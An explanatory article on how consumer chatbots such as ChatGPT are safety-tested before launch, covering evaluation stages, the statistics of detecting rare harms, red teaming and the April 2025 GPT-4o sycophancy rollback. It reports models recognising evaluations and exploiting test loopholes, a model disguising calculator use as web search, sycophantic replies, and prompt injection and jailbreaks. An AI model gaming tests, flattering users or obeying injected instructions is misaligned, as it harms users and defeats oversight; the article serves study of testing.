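# Safety testing before consumer AI launches, and what a small safety team can cover

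## How a consumer AI product is tested before launch

Safety testing is how a company tries to learn, before launch, what harm an AI product may do. The products discussed here are general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A safety team, whose main job is to find, measure and reduce harms from the company's products, does part of the testing. Product designers, outside specialists and other AI models do the rest. A launch is the public release of a new model, an update or a feature, and popular chatbots have launches often. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o alone in about a year. ChatGPT's testing is the easiest to follow because OpenAI has published a stage-by-stage account of its procedure.

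### The model and the product around it

A language model replies to an input, usually text, and training shapes how it tends to reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes a new version. Engineers take a base model, train it on good answers written by people or older models, and then run reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Different signals measure correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights affect the result, so adding a new signal, even a sensible one, weakens the influence of the old ones. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model, which can have a fault that none of the adjustments showed alone. OpenAI believes this happened with a GPT-4o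 update released in April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model was too flattering.

ChatGPT combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's first message), a memory of earlier conversations, classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, tools such as web search, and special rules for minors. OpenAI can change any of these other parts without retraining the model, and such changes can increase or reduce harm. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI found that memory had sometimes made the flattery worse, and its first remedy was to edit the system prompt.

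Both the model and the product include protections for teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to keep stricter limits with users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18, such as refusing romantic role-play. The product adds measures such as limits on sensitive content, break reminders and parental controls. Much of this depends on the age estimate, because a fifteen-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult rules.

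A company can also build a new product on an existing model without changing the model. In late September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on Astra and act without waiting for a prompt. Each dot browses the web for its user on its own cloud computer. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since let dots sign in to the user's accounts and pay for purchases, with the user confirming each payment. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone looks, whereas a bad chat answer mostly does harm when a person acts on it. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to Astra's safety documentation 26 days after first publishing the document.

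Testers therefore have to decide which version of the product to test. OpenAI runs its tests of harmful requests on the model without its surrounding safeguards, so that they don't hide the model's own failures. It tests teen safety with the teen protections switched on. For an August 2026 update, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning setting but measured safety at the lowest, where the model reasons least before it answers, because the vast majority of use happens there. Users of the same product may also get different models. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October 2026, users on the free and cheapest plans got GPT-6 Luna and other paying users got GPT-6 Sol, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

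### The path of a candidate model in spring 2025

A candidate model is a finished model that a company is considering for launch. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it reviewed candidates through offline evaluations, expert spot checks, safety evaluations and small A/B tests.

An evaluation is a repeatable test in which a model receives a fixed set of inputs and its outputs are scored, often by a grader, which is another model or a program that labels each output. Offline evaluations involve no live users. OpenAI's offline sets covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model. Its account does not name the team responsible for these evaluations. Tests like these are good at catching a decline in something already being measured, and staff can rerun them on every candidate, but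 they don't measure behaviour that no set covers. OpenAI did not describe them as able to block a launch.

Spot checks fill some of that gap. Experienced model designers, who know OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) very well, spent a good deal of time talking with each candidate. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks" internally. A designer can notice that a reply is cold, too eager or odd without having a test for it. But a designer can hold only a limited number of conversations, and the resulting impression is hard to weigh against good test scores. Spot checks had no fixed power to stop a launch, and in April 2025 OpenAI went ahead with one despite some testers' unease.

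A candidate that failed the safety evaluations could not launch, so OpenAI called them blocking evaluations. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users seeking dangerous help. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, but used those more to track progress than to hold up a release.

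OpenAI ran two further checks on some candidates. If a model might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI assessed whether it could help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For frontier models and risky new kinds of product, it also ran red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the product misbehave so that the company can fix the faults they find. Staff and outsiders both took part, looking for new risks as well as weaknesses against known ones. OpenAI wrote that red teaming had always counted in the final decision. By this description, an update that changed only an existing model's personality could reach the public without either check.

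After the safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test. It gave the candidate version to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was the only stage that tested ordinary use by ordinary people, so it could reveal problems that no tester had imagined, provided that users disliked them. It was poorly suited to detecting harms that users enjoy, and an average over all users can easily hide severe harm to a few. OpenAI described no rule by which an A/B result would block a launch, but in practice a favourable result could tip the decision towards launching.

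In the spring of 2025, only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and they tested mainly for misuse. People could raise doubts about a model that treated well-meaning users badly, but no formal check would block its launch.

### What later system cards show

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some launches, in which volunteers would try a model early and give direct feedback.

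The main public evidence of prelaunch testing is the system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from 2026, as a detailed report of its work on the models' safety risks before deployment. The developer writes the card, chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying it uses the scores internally as "one part" of its decisions. Cards also change after launch. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

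In early 2025 OpenAI wrote system cards for big launches. By the autumn of 2026 it also wrote them for routine changes to ChatGPT, and the range of tests had grown. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an October update, has headings for hallucination, deceptive behaviour towards users, cases that users had flagged, and mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users. These tests address more of the harms that the older review neglected. The headings are evidence that OpenAI ran the tests, but much weaker evidence that a bad score would have stopped the launch. The clearest new gate in the Astra card concerns a different risk. Astra models had to pass evaluations of alignment (roughly, whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) before OpenAI's staff could use them widely as coding agents.

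OpenAI has also changed its safety tests, because models were scoring near the top of the older ones. It built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations of the kind that occur in real use, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. Other tests cover self-harm and violence in conversations where the model has to infer the danger from context because no single message reveals it. These tests are useful for comparing models, but they cannot measure the harm rate, the share of conversations in which a harm occurs, because OpenAI picked the conversations for their difficulty. When GPT-6.2 arrived in ChatGPT in November 2026, OpenAI reported that adherence to its safety policy for minors in hard conversations had risen from 77–80% to 91–94%, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). That is a large gain, but it does not mean that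 6 to 9% of teenagers' conversations go wrong, or that hardly any do.

Programs now do much of the attacking in these tests. For Astra, OpenAI used attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, to check whether the model had learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the ones it had met. In a harder test, the attacker reads each reply and adapts over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it resists every one of *n* attempts. For example, a defence that works 99.79% of the time against a single attack would survive 100 independent attacks about 81% of the time (0.9979^100 ≈ 0.81). The 99.79% is Astra's average in an internal test of prompt injection, where malicious instructions are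 hidden in a web page or document that the model processes. Real attacks are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company also retries jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses have not returned.

A company can respond to a bad test result without cancelling the launch. OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors, so it adjusted the threshold at which they refuse high-risk requests. The blogger thezvi quotes this from the models' card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and notes that the change only partly made up for the weaker resistance.

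All of these tests have become harder to interpret. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A good score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it has detected a test.

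### What outside testers get to see

OpenAI has given outside groups access to its models before launch since GPT-4. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three arrangements. In an independent evaluation, an organisation applies its own methods to an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before release. In a methodology review, outsiders examine OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the tests required more infrastructure than most outside groups have. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and fill in a survey on how much the model helped. Biologists did this for GPT-5, using a version that answers any request, including harmful ones.

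Testers sometimes get extensive access to a model. Some organisations tested models with and without the safety measures, which separates what a model can do from what it will do with those measures in place. Others could check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. But tests of an early checkpoint cannot cover changes made in later training.

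Outside testers who get access sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications and must approve them in writing. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat even the outputs of a non-public model as confidential, though researchers may publish non-commercial work on the public version. So a tester who finds a fault before launch can tell OpenAI at once, but may have to wait for approval or the launch before telling anyone else. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the result.

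OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* announced a looser scheme, inviting individual researchers to apply by January 2025 for early use of upcoming models. OpenAI said the scheme would add to formal testing and red teaming, not replace them.

Outside testing is useful because it can contradict the company's own results. According to thezvi, OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress over the previous model, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. But outside testing covers a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI's list of independent evaluations covers biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims). On mental health and well-being, OpenAI says physicians and an expert council advise it. That leaves the company's own staff to do most of the testing for the everyday harms of a consumer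 chatbot.

### The use that the tests have to stand for

ChatGPT had one billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The number given at a press briefing on 2 December was still "more than 1.2 billion", according to Mediasat. Each user may hold many conversations, and people use the product in different ways. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with the head of the consumer product, reports 1.5 billion new images a week, 250 million weekly users of voice and dictation, and a shift over the past year from writing and coding help towards questions about health, money and other people.

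If each user held just one conversation a week, a tester who read one conversation a minute for 40 hours a week would read 2,400 of them, or one in every 500,000. Automated tests let a team check more conversations, but someone still has to decide what the tests should look for. The most important measure is coverage, the share of all harms that will occur in public use that the testing was able to detect.

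## How many tests it takes to see a rare harm

A company may have a good test for a harm and still miss it because the harm is rare and the company runs the test too few times. The chance of missing it can be calculated from the harm rate and the number of tests.

### The chance of seeing it at least once

Suppose that a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations. One test conversation passes without the harm with probability 1 − p. Two independent tests both pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that at least one test shows the harm is:

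1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a company that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). A tester who reads 2,400 conversations in a week has about a 2.4% chance of seeing at least one case. ChatGPT would have more than a billion conversations in a week if each user started only one, and a billion conversations would contain about 10,000 cases.

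Both results follow from np, the expected number of cases in n conversations, which is 0.1 for the 10,000 tests and 10,000 for the billion conversations. When p is small, the chance of missing the harm is very close to e^(−np), so a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to detect with the same probability. Even with 100,000 tests, where the expected number of cases is one, the company will see none about 37% of the time.

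A user who had one conversation a day would encounter this harm about once in 270 years. Across a billion conversations, the same product would still produce 10,000 cases.

### The rule of three

After a clean run, in which no test failed, a company knows n and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean run would have been a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

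Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the true rate of harm were 3/n or higher, at most about 5% of runs of n tests would show no harm. The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero, and we can't tell which from a run that shows no harm.

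To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a company needs about 300,000 tests in which the harm never appears. Even then, a billion conversations could contain up to 10,000 cases. If n tests find no harm, there could still be up to about 3N/n cases in N conversations. To bring that number down to one, the company would need three times as many tests as conversations, which is more than it could run before launching a popular chatbot.

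Drug companies have the same problem, because a trial may enrol a few thousand people before millions take the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, recommends the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and warns that the drug may still cause them. The article adds that the rule works for subgroups such as age groups, which matters for a chatbot with teenage users. If 300,000 test conversations showed no harm and 5% of them imitated teenagers, only those 15,000 count towards a claim about teenagers, and the upper bound on the rate of harm for that group is 1 in 5,000.

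A clean run also applies only to the candidate model that was tested. If test number 250,000 fails and engineers retrain the model to remove the fault, the result is a new candidate, and strictly speaking the count starts again. The earlier tests are still some evidence about the new model because the two are similar, but the formula doesn't account for that.

### What a clean result proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, written at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the formulas by hand. Kaur assumed the harm rates because developers publish few real ones.

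The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes every test, and the number of tests needed to reduce this chance to 5%.

| True harm rate | Clean result in 520 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 100,000 tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
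| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A test with no harmful responses to them puts the harm rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At that upper limit, a billion conversations would contain more than five million cases. But 520 prompts are plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 conversations. Safety benchmarks work well for common harms, and Kaur argues against critics who think they are close to worthless.

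The preprint also calculates how much a clean result should change a decision-maker's mind. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have harm rate p or half that rate. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, which makes the lower rate more likely. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts its probability from 50% to about 7%. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, the same run cuts it only to 49.9%, and a clean run of 100,000 prompts cuts it only to 38%.

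When a harm is rare, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a test with none. Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, one observed harm carries about 266 times as much information as a clean result. At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much information as one harm, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times.

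How much evidence a company should require before a launch depends on how bad a mistake would be. If it considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the product is unsafe, it should want those odds to fall by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 921,028 at 1 in 100,000.

Kaur's conclusion that no feasible benchmark can certify safety below a certain rate depends on an assumed ceiling of 100,000 independent tests. With that ceiling, a clean result can't halve the odds once the rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, so the 1-in-100,000 harm is just below the limit. A large company can run more tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations to check OpenAI's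 method of replaying old conversations through new models. A million independent tests would lower the limit to about 1.4 in a million, so where the limit falls depends largely on the budget.

Launch decisions often require comparing the candidate with the model already in use, which is harder than testing one model alone. A run of 299 prompts with no harmful response is enough to put one model's harm rate below 1 in 100. Kaur calculates that a company needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate is half the other's, when the higher rate is 1 in 100. That number grows in proportion to the harm's rarity, so at 1 in 100,000 the comparison would take about 3.7 million prompts for each model. An update could double the rate of a harm this rare, and the company would have almost no chance of noticing in an ordinary evaluation.

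Outsiders can apply the rule of three only if a developer publishes the number of tests and the number of failures. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact figures for both. None of the documents described how strongly the tests depended on one another.

### When 300,000 tests count for less

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs resemble real use and that the grader recognises every harm. Safety evaluations often break all three assumptions.

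Test writers usually write templates and vary them, and a model that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a run of 300,000 prompts gives about as much evidence as 88,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate of harm then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 29,000. The correction is approximate, but this kind of dependence always makes a run with no failures weaker evidence that the harm is rare.

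Kaur notes that for its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Those numbers support a harm rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. Users receive individual replies, but readers can't calculate the harm rate per reply because Anthropic didn't publish the number of bad replies.

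The second assumption fails more seriously, and running more tests doesn't fix the problem. Answering a million coding questions without harm puts no upper limit on a model's harm rate in conversations about self-harm. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which their designers meant them to imitate.

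Models' ability to recognise tests makes this mismatch worse. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified 98.9–100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

If the grader recognises only half of the harmful replies, the observable rate of harm falls to p/2, and the company needs 600,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. False alarms add to the work. Even a grader that wrongly flags only 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 tests, alongside about three real cases of a 1-in-100,000 harm, and someone has to read all of them to find the three.

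*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of treatments, says that when a trial reports no adverse events, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Chatbot testers can easily forget about duration, but some harms may take weeks of conversation to develop. A test of one short exchange cannot show such a harm, so p is zero for that test, however high the rate is among long-term users.

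### Forecasting from near misses

Testers ordinarily mark each input as a pass or a fail. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal 499 times and a harmful answer once. Testers who try that input only once will probably record a pass and miss that it is riskier than most.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used that information to predict failures that had not yet appeared. They measured each input's elicitation probability, the chance that a newly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For n inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the detection formula with a separate probability for each input.

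A few very risky inputs often account for most of the danger, and a larger sample of inputs will contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues' method estimates how much riskier. In a test of 900 queries, the query with the highest elicitation probability represents roughly the top 1 in 900, and the tenth highest represents the top 1 in 90. The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank as a share of all queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that these points will lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line to the top 1 in 90,000 gives a forecast for the riskiest query in a deployment 100 times the size of the test.

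The researchers tried this on models from Anthropic's Claude family, using automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each topic so they could check the forecasts against the real maximum. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

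Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was larger than that suggests, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so its errors leaned towards caution. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

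Most of these figures use a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or a key word in it. Jones and colleagues chose this measure to save computing, because they could read it from the model's output probabilities without sampling whole answers. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained the key word. Their predictions there of whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time. They also got usable forecasts in a test without an attacker, in which they varied a model's standing instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

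The method has serious limits for a consumer launch. It assumes users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but people find new uses for a product and attackers adapt to it. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change its slope. The researchers checked the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. To stay within that range for a billion conversations, a company would need a million test queries and a good estimate of each one's elicitation probability.

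The forecasts also need near misses, meaning test queries that carry some risk of the harm without causing it. A set of 900 queries may show the pattern if many conversations carry a small risk of the 1-in-100,000 harm and a few carry a larger one. But if only one unusual kind of conversation causes the harm, 900 ordinary queries will give no sign of it.

### Estimating tail risks

A low elicitation probability takes many samples to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. The paper first shows how much harm a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When one Llama model with eight billion parameters gave a single answer,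 choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 answers, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Their shortcut is importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. This version often gives harmful answers, which a grader identifies. The researchers then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. To estimate how often the original model gives a harmful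 answer, the researchers add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers sampled, including the harmless ones.

The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no instance of the behavior about 95% of the time. The technique also worked for flattery and false statements in reply to harmless but leading questions. These are closer to the everyday harms of a chatbot, though the researchers used only 20 questions for each.

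The researchers also had a different model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to one model, the probability rose from about one in a million to about one in five. A test set with only one wording of each request can therefore be very misleading about how a model responds to people who ask for the same thing in their own words.

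Angell and colleagues then made good predictions of the worst risk among queries they had set aside. However, they split the reworded queries at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. Entirely new requests would be a harder test.

Importance sampling of this kind requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A company has these for its own models, but an outside tester of a closed model usually doesn't. The experiments covered only single exchanges with small models that answer without a reasoning stage, and the estimates are no more accurate than the grader. The estimates give the risk once someone has made a certain request. To get the harm rate, a company must multiply that risk by how often people make the request, which it has to learn from real use.

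Related work has estimated lower rates in simpler settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small models would produce one chosen token (a word or part of a word) that was too rare to find by random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in models with no more than four layers. Which method they judged best depended on whether an underestimate or a false alarm would be worse. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) covers wrong answers on tests that models almost always pass. Failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%. None of these results shows that the methods would work equally well for replies that encourage someone's delusion, which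 a program can't recognise as easily as a chosen token or a wrong answer.

### Whether red teaming escapes the limits

A red-teamer might object that skilled testers look for rare failures by targeting weak points, not by sampling at random. In an afternoon, they may find failures that a million random conversations would miss.

The statistics partly support this. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine, about the same drop as from 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Those success rates are hypothetical, but a failed campaign is evidence of safety whenever testers are more likely to succeed against unsafe models than acceptable ones.

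A failed attempt to break a model is weak evidence of safety if the campaign breaks acceptable models almost as often as unsafe ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. A company can estimate the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign on a model it knows has the fault, but Kaur writes that hardly any laboratory reports the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each informed by the last reply, has completed only one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start with another tester or another random seed.

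Even a very successful red-teaming campaign leaves the harm rate unknown. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write that automated red teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" because it deliberately moves towards prompts that cause failures. Their method is meant to search for extreme behaviour while still estimating its probability. It draws prompts from a fixed random process, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave excessively long responses. But the estimates hold only for prompts from that artificial process, and the researchers say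 these figures do not measure how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. If a tester gets a harmful reply on the fortieth attempt, ordinary users might meet the same fault in 1 conversation in 1,000 or 1 in 10 billion. The tester's result is consistent with either rate. Among a billion conversations, the first rate means a million cases and the second probably means none.

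For some harms, the rate in ordinary use matters little. If a prompt gets a model to help with a weapon, the company should fix the problem however rare it is, because attackers search for such prompts too, and anyone can use one once it is published. With a harm such as bad health advice, the company has to decide whether to delay the launch, add a warning or accept the risk for now. To decide, it needs to know roughly how many people the harm will reach, and it can learn this only from inputs that occur about as often in the test as in real use.

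## Testing for known harms and finding unknown ones

A company can't run 300,000 tests for a harm that nobody has thought of. The detection formula and the rule of three both need a grader that recognises the harm, and a grader needs a definition of it. Before a company works out how many tests to run, it has to check whether anyone there has identified the harm and built a test for it.

### Running tests, building tests and searching

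When a company has named a harm and has a test for it, it still has to run the test well. Requests for help with weapons are a standard example. The team runs the test on every candidate model, uses enough varied prompts to detect the rate it cares about, and replaces the prompts once models score near the top. Extra computing power helps a lot with this work.

Computing power helps much less when a known harm has no test yet. Someone has to define the behaviour precisely enough that two people would label the same reply the same way. They then have to collect conversations in which it could occur, check the grader against human judgement and decide what score is bad enough to stop a launch. This work is slow and requires skilled people. Until they finish, the company can learn almost nothing about this harm from good scores on its other tests.

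An unknown harm is one that nobody at the company has named before it occurs. People have to look for it without a checklist, by talking with the model, reading real conversations, studying users and following up odd complaints. Only this kind of search finds faults such as "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model used its web browser to do sums while appearing to search.

Whether a harm is known depends on the company, and one company may have tested for years for a harm that another has never considered. Knowing about a harm is also not enough to prevent it. Sexual images of real people made without their consent were a known harm long before Grok's image editing produced them.

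### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is an unusually well-documented case of a known harm that had no test. OpenAI published its own account, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The harm was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI found that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

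The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

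Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version known internally as HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, also generally looked good.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and its A/B tests also relied partly on users' ratings and preferences. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then does well in the A/B test for the same reason. HH's success was good evidence that the training had produced a model users liked, but not that training for users' approval was a good idea.

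The objections came from the people who had talked with the model. A team called Model Behavior, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the specific problem before OpenAI made its decision. Either way, the testers had no score to compare with the A/B result. OpenAI launched the update because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

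The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

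The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Public complaints also gave a lopsided picture of the harm, because people who enjoyed the flattery had much less reason to object than those who disliked it. In March, some users had written to Altman that they'd had incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases extend beyond the few days of HH, and a journalists' count can't give a harm rate or show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

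Sycophancy was a known harm by April 2025. Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it, the company's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process.

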